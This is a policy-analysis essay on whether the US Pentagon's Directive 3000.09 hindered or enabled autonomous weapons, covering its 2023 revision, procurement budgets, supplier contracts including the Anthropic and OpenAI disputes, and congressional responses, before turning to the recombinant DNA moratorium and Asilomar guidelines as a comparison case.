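Gubrud also cites a finding by the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers to the Pentagon, that "material obstacles" were inhibiting the broad acceptance of autonomy. This evidence is weaker than it looks. The main obstacles described in the board's report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), are poor design, badly coordinated research, and the rush to send unmanned systems to war without enough training. The board was discussing unmanned systems in general, and its examples of underused technology included automatic landing and returning to base after losing contact. It did find that some military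 leaders imagined computers "taking uncontrolled action", and that these worries were limiting adoption in some cases. But most of the obstacles it described were not objections to autonomous weapons, and an approval procedure for weapons would not have removed them.

Gubrud also cites a poll in which Americans who opposed autonomous weapons outnumbered supporters by two to one. People with closer ties to the military were more likely to be strongly opposed. But the poll took place in May 2013, six months after the directive, so it can't measure the resistance that the directive supposedly overcame. If anything, it suggests that many people with military connections remained unpersuaded. Public opinion may also not have been delaying the weapons. In *Stopping killer robots* (2014), Gubrud wrote that the major powers would not seriously consider a ban without substantial pressure from civil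 society.

That leaves the lawyers as the most important objectors, because they were the people whose signatures a weapon needed.

### Gubrud's argument and the text

Gubrud argues that the military had long resisted autonomous weapons, and that the directive permitted them under requirements barely stricter than those for any other weapon. Many weapons would be exempt even from these requirements because they would count as semi-autonomous. Gubrud concludes that the directive overrode this resistance and showed industry that the Pentagon was serious about autonomous weapons.

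The claim about permission is correct, since no clause forbids any type of autonomous weapon and the three officials may approve any weapon that meets the criteria. But Gubrud exaggerates in also saying that the directive supports the technology "without delay". A project that needs senior review has to stop twice for approval, and the directive sets no deadline for an answer.

Horowitz unexpectedly agrees with Gubrud about how strict the requirements are, calling them "commonsense requirements that any weapon system should be able to meet". Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, disagrees. In *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, he describes the review as "incredibly rigorous" and points out how hard it is to get those three signatures.

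Both views make sense, because the criteria are ordinary but the approval process is unusual. A weapon needs six approvals, and a single refusal stops it. If each approval had an independent 80% chance, the weapon would have about a one in four chance of getting through (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). The real odds would probably be better, since the officials would talk to one another and anyone who had approved development would be inclined to approve fielding. But a programme manager would still have reason to avoid the process.

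Gubrud's strongest point is about the semi-autonomous category. Gubrud's example, in a post published by The New Atlantis (2015), is Lockheed Martin's Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which can scan a wide area for an enemy fleet, identify target ships among civilian vessels and coordinate its attack with other missiles. In a 2013 test, the missile broke off contact with its operators halfway to the target area and chose which of three ships to hit, according to *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill* (Markoff, 2014). DARPA, the Pentagon agency that developed the missile, calls it "semi-autonomous" on its *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile* page. Gubrud says that this label spared the missile senior review.

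Whether the label is right depends on what counts as a "specific target group". If an operator picks an enemy fleet and the missile picks a ship in it, the operator has arguably selected the group. That is much harder to argue if the operator picks only a stretch of ocean where a fleet might be. The clause about homing missiles is even looser. It requires tactics that maximize the probability of detecting only the right targets but sets no minimum, so the best available tactics could comply even if that probability were low.

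The directive contains two safeguards that Gubrud's article leaves out. A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle must not start selecting its own targets if it loses contact with its operator. Commanders must also ensure that nobody modifies a weapon to work outside the exempt uses without senior review. Gubrud worried that a trivial modification could make a semi-autonomous weapon fully autonomous. That may be technically true, but making the change without approval would break the rules. Neither safeguard affects the anti-ship missile much, because a crewed bomber launched it and it could already choose between ships without modification.

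The directive's text gives less support to the claim that it overrode the resistance. It let lawyers keep their veto and required them to review each weapon both before development and before fielding. The deputy secretary could waive every requirement except this legal review. A lawyer who believed in 2003 that no autonomous weapon could be lawful could have said the same in 2013 and been just as hard to bypass. The directive may have made it harder to justify rejecting every such weapon, because official policy now assumed that some would pass. But Gubrud gives no example of a lawyer, or anyone else, who changed their mind because of the directive.

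By 2015 Gubrud was also claiming, in a post in The New Atlantis, that "strong proponents of autonomous weapons" had cleverly written the policy to direct attention towards futuristic machines and away from weapons already on the way. The post cites no document or witness for this. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the directive, fits the description to some extent, since Freedburg (2023), in *DoD’s Clarified AI Policy Flashes ‘Green Light’ for Robotic Weapons*, calls Scharre a longtime advocate of military drones and AI. But Scharre told C4ISRNET, in *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons?*, that the directive lays out a process without answering the larger question of what the department's policy on autonomy is. If its chief drafter thought it left that question open, the directive was a rather weak announcement that the Pentagon was serious.

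One later document does use the directive as Gubrud's theory predicts. In 2016 the Defense Science Board published another study of autonomy, in which it expected scepticism and resistance to autonomous weapons. According to C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016), the board said the most important points for the public were that the directive contained "no proscriptions" on developing lethal autonomous weapons and that developing them would take a much more rigorous review. An official body was therefore citing the rule as both permission and reassurance, but it was advising on what to tell a doubtful public, and we don't know whether anyone was reassured. Almost four years after the directive, the board still found barriers to using autonomy in operations and a need to build trust in it, and it considered its recommendations on these problems far more urgent than any single programme.

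### The people who thought it was a ban

In its review of the 2012 policy, Human Rights Watch called the directive "in effect a moratorium" on fully autonomous weapons. It treated the list of exempt uses as everything the Pentagon allowed, and the senior review as a way for officials to waive the prohibition in some cases. But as worded, the directive requires the normal approval process for weapons on the list and a longer one for the rest.

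Under either reading, no weapon outside the list goes ahead without the three signatures. But someone who thinks they are asking for an exception to a ban will expect a refusal, and may not bother to apply.

Human Rights Watch also wrongly thought the directive required a human "in the loop" for lethal force, but its concern about the urgent-need waiver was reasonable. It complained that the directive never defined an urgent need, and called the waiver a loophole within a loophole. A few months before the directive came out, the Defense Science Board had reported that the autonomy technologies then in the field had bypassed formal testing because of the pressing demands of recent wars.

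According to Horowitz, many people inside the Pentagon also believed that autonomous weapons were forbidden. Lauren Kahn, whose Lawfare article reported that some leaders saw the directive as a barricade, blames the directive's failure to explain clearly what the review was for. In *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2023), she writes that this lack of clarity "cast a shadow" over the development of any battlefield technology with some autonomy.

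The best documented example is Colonel Marc Pelini, who was in charge of capabilities and requirements at the Pentagon's office for defending against small drones. In February 2021 he said that existing policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorize an attack. Allen pointed out in the CSIS commentary that the policy had no such requirement, and that defending a base against drones was one of the uses it exempted from senior review. Pelini helped decide what these defences should be able to do, so his mistake could have affected the equipment itself.

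Allen's other example is less convincing. In April 2021 General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, said that he would not accept lethal force against people without a human in the decision, and that this position was "well within our current policies". Allen takes this as a misreading of the directive, but Murray could hold a stricter view than the policy requires and still be well within it.

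By 2025, Horowitz was arguing that three myths about the directive were holding autonomy back: that it prohibits some or all autonomous weapons, that it requires a human in the loop, and that it restricts research and prototyping. He thinks the technology is ready, but the myths make people afraid of the bureaucracy. Horowitz helped rewrite the directive and knows it as well as anyone, but he also wants the military to adopt autonomy faster and has a stake in showing that the policy isn't the obstacle. Horowitz, Kahn and Allen don't name any project that was cancelled or postponed because of a misreading.

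The directive also probably didn't create the belief that a human must be in the loop. Canning's 2006 presentation, given six years before the directive, already described a requirement for an operator in the weapons-release loop. Pelini and others may have been repeating an old norm and assuming that the written policy agreed with it. If so, the directive didn't slow them down, because they would have insisted on an operator anyway. But it didn't override their resistance either, since more than eight years later a colonel responsible for requirements still hadn't heard that the norm was optional.

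### A review that nobody used

In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review", according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. The Congressional Research Service reported the same year that it knew of no weapon that had gone through one. In 2022, almost ten years after the procedure was created, Horowitz, by then a Pentagon official, confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*.

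The Pentagon later became less forthcoming. On 30 January 2023, five days after a revised directive took effect, campaigners asked an official whether any weapon had gone through the old review. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) records that the official declined to comment on individual weapons. Breaking Defense called this a stark contrast to the clarity of the 2019 statement.

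In August 2023 a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy told DefenseScoop that "we have started that process" but said the details were classified. A month later a spokesperson would not say whether any weapon had been through it. The first reviews seem to have begun in 2023, but these officials did not name a weapon or give the outcome of a review.

The 2019 statement shows that the three officials did not keep rejecting weapons in the early years. If the directive slowed anything before 2019, it was because people expected trouble with the review and never applied. But the lack of applications could also mean that they found a way around the review, that their weapons were exempt, or that they had nothing to submit.

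Allen says in the CSIS commentary that perhaps the strongest proof of the review's rigour is that no organization "has even tried" it, but the same would be true if the review were easy and nobody had wanted one. Scharre told Freedburg that the old directive required a review without explaining how to start one or whom to talk to, which is a better reason to think that the procedure put people off. If that was the problem, clearer instructions should have led to reviews, and the official's remark in August 2023 suggests that they did. But AI had also improved by then, and the war in Ukraine had shown how useful autonomy could be when jamming cut the link between a drone and its pilot.

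People may also have avoided the review by keeping their weapons in the semi-autonomous category. Just Security reports that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously but the military fields them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". If engineers add a radio link so that an operator has to pick the targets, the rule has held back full autonomy. But if they build a weapon that can operate fully autonomously and the military only instructs crews not to use it that way, the technology has advanced as fast as it would have without the rule. The military could then use the weapon autonomously soon after a change of policy, without years of further development.

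The autonomous weapons that the US already had never appeared in the record because the directive exempted them. Phalanx had been in service since 1980 and the Patriot air-defence system since 1984, and both can engage incoming threats automatically. The directive left defensive systems like these to the ordinary procedures, so it neither delayed them nor made them possible.

There may also have been very few candidate weapons. Horowitz says that some of what was technically possible by 2023 had been science fiction a decade earlier. Even Gubrud wrote that the military never intended to replace foot soldiers with autonomous lethal robots during the 2010s. But deterrence can also cause such a shortage, since people don't usually develop a weapon they expect their superiors to refuse. To tell whether it did, a researcher would need internal records of ideas that people raised and then dropped,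 and nobody has published any.

Exemptions and immature technology probably explain most of the silence in the early years. Avoidance and deterrence are more plausible explanations late in the decade, when the technology was better and officers like Pelini were working on systems that could have used it.

### What would have happened without the directive

The anti-ship missile would probably have gone ahead without the directive. According to DARPA, the demonstration programme ran from 2009 to 2013, so it was about three years old when the directive appeared in November 2012, and it became an official Navy programme in February 2014. The directive may have helped by confirming that a missile of this kind needed no special approval, but none had been required before. At most, the semi-autonomous category settled doubts about whether such a weapon was acceptable, and there is no evidence that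 those doubts were delaying the missile.

Without the directive, fully autonomous weapons would probably have faced the same obstacles as in 2003, namely sceptical lawyers and an informal rule that an operator should approve each attack. Both obstacles remained after 2012, and the directive added six approvals. Unless it changed how the lawyers or commanders thought, it made these weapons harder to develop, at least on paper. The conclusion would be different if the US would otherwise have adopted a ban, but it was not about to do so in 2012.

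Gubrud's phrase "full speed ahead" describes what the policy allowed better than it describes the pace of development. Shortly after Gubrud's article appeared in 2013, the New York Times reported that the US military "lags" in developing unmanned ground vehicles, which some readers took as a rebuttal. Gubrud replied in The New Atlantis that the two articles didn't contradict each other, and noted that the newspaper was comparing the Pentagon with Google.

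The directive could also have sped up autonomous weapons development in other countries. In the 2015 post, Gubrud describes an article by Dmitry Rogozin, the Russian deputy prime minister in charge of military industries, as perhaps the closest thing to an official Russian response to the directive. Rogozin called on Russian industry to build robotic systems that could strike on their own. But by Gubrud's account, the American achievements he wanted Russia to match were machines like BigDog, a walking robot. That suggests the Russians were reacting to American technology, and they might have done so whatever the Pentagon's policy was.

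Horowitz, who defends the directive, gives the clearest account of how it could speed up autonomous weapons. He writes that it reminds senior leaders to take an extra look at weapons that might "raise eyebrows" or that operators might hesitate to use, and that putting weapons through the review can "increase trust and confidence among warfighters". Gubrud feared this same process, which Horowitz considers good. His account also fits the Defense Science Board's 2012 finding that operators did not trust unmanned systems to work as intended.

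Some of that trust would be deserved, because the review requires realistic tests. Soldiers might also trust a weapon simply because senior officials had approved it, which would make it more legitimate without making it safer. But both effects require a weapon that has gone through the review, and none had until at least 2022.

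## Signalling demand to suppliers: autonomous weapons policy since 2023

Until at least 2022, no weapon had gone through the senior review that the Pentagon created for autonomous weapons in 2012, so suppliers had never seen one pass or fail. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks approved a new version of Directive 3000.09 in January 2023. By 2026 the Pentagon was asking Congress for about $54 billion for one group devoted to autonomous warfare. Gubrud had argued that the original directive showed vendors the Pentagon was a serious buyer. If a safety rule can have that effect, it should be visible in the years since 2023.

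### What changed in January 2023

The directive grew from 15 pages to 24, according to Freedberg. It kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the two rounds of senior review. Much of the new material explains how to get a weapon through those reviews. A full-page flowchart shows officials the series of go/no-go decisions. A permanent working group, with members from the policy, research, acquisition, legal, AI and testing offices, advises on whether a weapon needs the review and helps the senior officials carry it out. Scharre (2023) points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the old directive didn't make clear where to send a request. Requests now go to the under secretary for policy.

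The ethical principles in the new version date from 2020, when the Pentagon adopted them for all its AI. They require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can switch off a system that behaves in ways they didn't intend. How these principles related to the directive had been unclear until the revision established that they apply to weapons.

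The new exemptions matter more to anyone hoping to sell a weapon. In 2012 the Pentagon exempted supervised autonomous weapons from senior approval if they defended a staffed base or crewed vehicle against sudden or mass attack. According to Scharre, the weapon had to be in the same place as the people, who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Since 2023 the exemption has also covered weapons located elsewhere on the network and those defending a vehicle or ship that has no crew. Scharre's example is the Aegis air-defence system, which the Pentagon could now put on an uncrewed ship without senior signatures.

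The exemption for uncrewed vehicles isn't even limited to sudden or mass attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Freedberg that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work" here, because a drone in enemy territory could count almost any shot as self-defence. A robot dog carrying supplies could have its own autonomous cannon, as long as it fired only at equipment. (Tanks count as equipment, although they usually have people in them.)

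Freedberg also thinks a defensive weapon could keep firing after losing contact with its remote supervisor. This is doubtful because the exemption covers only "operator-supervised" weapons, and an operator who cannot see or stop a weapon is not really supervising it.

Several other changes made the rule stricter, as shown by a comparison of Scharre's notes with the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

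| Change in 2023 | Effect on someone who wants to build a weapon |
|---|---|
| Flowchart, working group and a named office to apply to | Easier |
| Exemptions for networked defence and for defending uncrewed vehicles | Easier |
| Testing must "provide sufficient confidence" in a weapon, where the old text said "ensure" | Slightly easier |
| A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs senior review, unless its use is exempt | Harder |
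| A substantially modified weapon needs senior review again | Harder |
| A weapon must keep its attacks within an intended area, as well as an intended time | Harder |
| The acquisition process must include a record of why a weapon is exempt | Harder to avoid the review |

Before the last change, Scharre says, a weapon could move through the whole acquisition system without anyone having to ask whether it needed the review.

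### Green light or minor changes

Michael Klare, of the Arms Control Association, told Freedberg that he thought the revision was meant to "give a green light to commanders and project managers", because they would now know what they had to go through and which criteria to satisfy. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, said the revision "facilitates" the development of autonomous weapons as long as the Pentagon follows existing law and its own ethical principles. She added that it did nothing to curb their spread.

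Pentagon officials described the policy's purpose in much the same way, though they approved of it. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the policy was designed to let the department develop and field autonomous weapons safely, responsibly and lawfully if it needed to. In the Department of Defense's announcement, Hicks said the update would help the US remain the global leader in safety as well as in developing and deploying new systems.

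Horowitz told reporters that the updated directive contained "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and that the Pentagon had released it because of bureaucratic timelines. The Pentagon has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and this one was ten years old.

Klare and Horowitz can both be right, because Horowitz was mostly discussing what the Pentagon permits and Klare was discussing how hard it is to get permission. A flowchart and a named office could shorten the weapons review, much as formal FDA guidance shortened reviews in Stern's study of heart devices.

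But "minor" understates the exemptions, which cut the number of signatures needed from six to none for a supervised weapon that defends an uncrewed ship.

Because of the ten-year deadline, the revision can also be compared with cancelling the directive. If Hicks had cancelled it, autonomous weapons would have gone through the ordinary acquisition process and legal review, so the revision probably slowed them down by keeping an extra obstacle in place. It was probably still faster than reissuing the 2012 text, because it removed some confusion and two kinds of review.

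### From a rule to a sale

The green light Klare described was for people inside the Pentagon. None of the experts Freedberg quotes mentions suppliers, who also need a reason to spend their own money. For a rule to influence a supplier, the supplier has to believe that the Pentagon could approve its weapon, some office has to want to buy it, and Congress has to provide the money.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm thinks there is a 50% chance that the Pentagon would approve its weapon and a 10% chance that there will be a budget for it. If the two are independent, the chance of a sale is their product, 5%. A clearer procedure that raises the chance of approval to 80% raises the chance of a sale by only 3 percentage points, to 8%. But if the chance of a budget is 60%, the same clarification raises the chance of a sale by 18 points, from 30% to 48%. The 2023 revision could therefore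 have mattered little to suppliers at the time and a good deal more three years later.

The first big programme after the revision was Replicator, which Hicks announced in August 2023. The Pentagon aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, mainly to counter China's advantage in numbers. It put together about $500 million for fiscal 2024 and requested about the same for 2025. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group later took over the work. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for the group, roughly 240 times its earlier budget of $225 million.

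The Pentagon is also expanding its organisation for unmanned and autonomous systems. In July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a new manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, and each armed service will set up a component of it (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

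*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports the timetable that the project's leaders set on 30 November. They plan to propose a commander to the president by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly operational by 1 October 2027. A new command of this kind needs a law from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't pass one. The command's mission includes "integrating the Joint Force and industry" to build affordable unmanned systems quickly. For suppliers, this is a much more direct sign of demand than a procedure for approving weapons.

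Even so, the $54 billion is only a request, and suppliers care about whether the money will keep coming. The Senate Appropriations Committee writes in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that "the surest way to demonstrate consistent demand is consistent budgeting". It complains that the administration had moved long-term purchases into one-time funding, undercutting the stable signals that encourage private investment. It also notes that almost a year after Congress passed an earlier one-time sum, the Pentagon had committed only half of it.

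Not all of this should be counted as spending on autonomous weapons. One of the first weapons the Pentagon named for Replicator was the Switchblade 600, a small drone that crashes into its target. Just Security describes earlier versions as largely piloted by a human operator, who gave up control only for the final dive. Such a drone is semi-autonomous under the directive and has never needed senior review. The new command's mission statement is about "unmanned capabilities", which could include many remotely piloted drones. Nobody outside the government can tell how much of the $54 billion would buy weapons that choose their own targets.

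The senior review also comes fairly late in a weapon's development, after research and prototyping. In 2023 Freedberg noted that even the most advanced programmes, such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the Navy's Sea Hunter ship, were still experimental. A supplier could therefore earn money from autonomous weapons for years before senior Pentagon officials had to approve them.

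### How suppliers describe their products

The directive could also affect what suppliers build and how they describe it. Just Security's example is Anduril, a defence company whose Altius drones can recognize and track targets by themselves and hunt in coordinated swarms. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an "operator on the loop", meaning someone who watches and can step in. That would put it in the directive's operator-supervised category. But in 2023 Anduril's chief executive said that an operator makes the final decision on each attack, which would make the Altius semi-autonomous.

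Under the 2023 text, a weapon is exempt from review as semi-autonomous only if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function" autonomously. A supplier can build a drone that can attack by itself, describe operator approval as part of its intended use, and argue that it needs no review. Just Security predicts that contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. If so, the rule encourages firms to develop the technology while including operator approval in the design or the manual.

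Anduril's use of "on the loop" is still weak evidence of a demand signal. The phrase is common jargon, and an officer buying drones might want an operator supervising them regardless of the directive. It would be much stronger evidence if an investor cited the directive in a prospectus or board paper as a reason to fund a weapons firm.

### Ukraine, China and procurement

Russia invaded Ukraine eleven months before the Pentagon revised the directive, and drone jamming there has given armies a strong reason to want autonomy. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small quadcopters. According to Just Security, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the signal and use onboard vision to identify and prioritize targets.

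Those asking for the money in Washington cite war, rivals and slow procurement. Hegseth named the team setting up the new command after the Battle of Agincourt, where English longbows beat French knights in expensive armour, and said that cheap, mass-produced drones could likewise defeat costly weapons. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the command was meant to address an acquisition system that couldn't keep up with technology. The Senate Appropriations Committee justified its recommendations by citing China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the military's slowness to learn from modern battlefields. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that senior officials have also said the US may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

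Officials might not mention the directive even if it had made all this possible, because people rarely credit a rule for allowing what they did. The timing is better evidence of its role. The January 2023 directive was in force both when the autonomous warfare group had $225 million and when the Pentagon asked for $54 billion. An unchanged rule can't by itself explain a 240-fold increase. At most, it was one of the conditions that allowed other causes to produce that increase.

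The programmes may also have influenced use of the rule. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, suggested that the programme might push the Pentagon to decide sooner about weapons that kill without an operator's approval. An official who has promised thousands of drones within two years has a strong reason to get the review done. In that case, the growth in spending would have led people to use the review, rather than the review leading to more spending.

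None of this shows whether the US has more autonomous weapons than it would have had without the policy. The Congressional Research Service says officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country is developing them. Just Security found no reports that the US has deployed an offensive weapon with full autonomy, though it lists Project Whiplash, an effort to build armed autonomous jet skis, among the projects that could eventually lead to one.

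### The dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to speed up its use of AI. These companies can refuse to work on weapons, so their choices are a good test of whether official policy reassures suppliers.

In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered a new policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, the Arms Control Association reports. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was willing to adapt its terms but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not object to such weapons in principle. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), he said they "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's most advanced AI systems were "simply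 not reliable enough" to power them.

Directive 3000.09 arguably makes a separate limit from Anthropic unnecessary. It requires realistic testing and evidence that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy who is trying to interfere with it, so if Claude is too unreliable, a weapon that depends on it should fail testing.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made something like this argument in February 2026, when he said that the Pentagon had offered to acknowledge its existing policies on autonomous weapons in writing. But he also complained, for reasons unrelated to safety, that the military might get used to a company's models and then be unable to use them in an urgent situation. Even a supplier with sensible limits would cause that problem.

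OpenAI found the existing policy more acceptable. At the end of February it reached an agreement with the Pentagon for classified work and published some of the terms. The terms cite Directive 3000.09 and rule out using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI said the agreement fixed these policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes to them would not loosen the terms.

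OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon is the clearest example of a supplier relying on the directive. OpenAI might have written its own prohibition, but it referred to the Pentagon's safety rule instead, and could tell its staff and the public that protections existed. It is harder to say whether the directive changed OpenAI's decision, because the company had commercial reasons to sign and might have found other wording without the directive. The directive also doesn't require an operator to approve each attack, so a promise to respect human control wherever Pentagon policy requires it may exclude little.

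Anthropic's refusal is evidence against a strong version of the legitimation argument. The company had no objection in principle, but it didn't consider the senior review enough, even though the review had existed for 13 years. The Pentagon responded with coercion. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it. A district court issued a preliminary injunction in Anthropic's favour on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court denied the company a stay, which the Congressional Research Service says undid the injunction.

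The immediate practical effect on autonomous weapons was probably small, since the Pentagon is not publicly known to be using Claude or any other frontier AI model in them.

### The rewrite that Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and made it harder for suppliers to keep their own limits on how their products are used. Agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that the military depends on. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) interpreted this as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

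A government that can punish or replace a reluctant supplier has less need to reassure it. The order to rewrite the directive came about three months after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic became public. It shows the weakness of suppliers relying on official policy instead of their own limits, because the customer can change the policy.

The deadline for updating the January 2023 directive passed on 3 September. In late July, Just Security still described the update as pending, and as of early December there appears to be no public report of a new version. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued a new version without publishing it. Either way, the 2023 directive remains the latest public version.

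In the memorandum, Trump called on agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which suggests fewer or faster reviews, but he also called for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A new version could also bring more systems under review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon agreed, companies that sell targeting software might need senior review for the first time.

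Just Security recommends that the Pentagon clarify what counts as a "specific target group". Its example is a swarm of drones that a brigade sends to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks, which has scattered by the time the drones arrive. If a semi-autonomous swarm may then search the area for individual tanks, the category covers a great deal, and a supplier can sell such a swarm without the senior review and six signatures it would otherwise need.

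Trump also ordered the Pentagon to review the directive every year, which CSIS says puts it on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Frequent reviews could keep the rules up to date with the technology, but they also make it harder for a supplier to know which rules will apply when its weapon is ready. A firm that takes five years to develop a weapon might see the rules change five times. A firm that expects easier rules next year has a reason to delay its application, though it can continue its research.

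In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops, and whether anyone had properly analysed the risks in 90 days. He warned that an incident with a hastily fielded weapon could lead other countries to restrict American access to their bases or airspace, and that an adversary might deliberately trigger such an incident. If countries did restrict access, loosening the rule would have sped up fielding at first but then made the weapons much harder to use.

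### Pressure from Congress

Congress has responded mostly by demanding information. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the secretary of defense to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain it. The fiscal 2025 act added a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver of the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) had urged the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers, and these laws partly meet the first request.

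All three impose procedural requirements on the officials who run the approval process. They make it riskier for an official to approve something embarrassing, because members of Congress will hear about it and can cut the budget. They don't let Congress veto a weapon or a waiver.

A Senate bill would go further. On 8 June 2026 the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced rules for autonomous weapons and military AI, and two days later the Republican-led Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence act that largely follows them. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would write the 2023 review process into law, require weapons to record how they select targets, and set up a database of failures and near misses. It would also set a substantive limit by banning the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

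But the committee used the same bill to promote the technologies it was trying to restrain. It urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them and recommended creating a command for robotics and autonomous systems, more than three months before Hegseth announced one. The Arms Control Association says the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons.

If the review became law, Trump couldn't abolish it with a memorandum. It would remain an obstacle, but suppliers would also know they could still seek approval through it when their weapons were ready. Companies with doubts like Anthropic's might find a law more reassuring than a directive, since the customer couldn't rewrite it alone.

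How strict the law is in practice would depend heavily on testing. The draft assigns the Pentagon's operational testing office to check whether weapons work in realistic conditions, but the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. An understaffed office could build up a backlog that delays weapons, or approve them after a superficial check. In late October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include robust safeguards in the final act.

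## Ending a moratorium and reassuring investors: recombinant DNA

In 1974 biologists halted some of their own recombinant DNA experiments, and a year later they agreed on rules for starting again. Their case can show what happens when a safety framework replaces a moratorium, unlike the case of autonomous weapons, where nobody had halted work before the Pentagon wrote Directive 3000.09.

The experiments involved recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms, a technique also called gene splicing. An enzyme cuts the DNA at particular points and leaves "sticky ends", which can join to other DNA cut by the same enzyme. A scientist can therefore attach a frog gene to a plasmid, a small piece of DNA that floats inside a bacterium, and put the plasmid back into bacteria. When the bacteria multiply, they copy the frog gene too. John Morrow, Stanley Cohen and Herbert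 Boyer did this in 1973. According to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, their experiment suggested that bacteria could become factories for drugs.

Researchers usually used *E. coli*, which is easy to grow but also lives in the human gut. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, explains that most laboratories used a strain that biologists generally believed could no longer live outside the laboratory. Microbiologists still worried that it might come into contact with the strains in people's intestines. One fear was a gut bacterium that caused cancer. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford had planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, but Berg called off the experiment after other scientists objected.

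### From a halt to a set of rules

In July 1974 eleven scientists, chaired by Berg, published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), which called for a voluntary moratorium on some experiments. They asked scientists everywhere not to give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and not to link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids. They wanted people to think carefully before splicing other animal DNA into bacteria, but didn't ask them to stop. They admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of this research, to have a committee write guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

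The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. According to Cobb (2025) in *Money and murder*, about 150 people attended, mostly American scientists, along with 16 journalists. In their report, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) said that most of the work should go ahead, with containment matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk, and described four levels of containment.

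| Containment | Main precautions | An experiment it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, access for staff only, safety cabinets for work that creates a fine spray | Putting frog DNA into the safest bacteria available |
| Moderate | Gloves, filters on vacuum lines, low air pressure to keep germs in, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory | Putting mammal DNA into bacteria |
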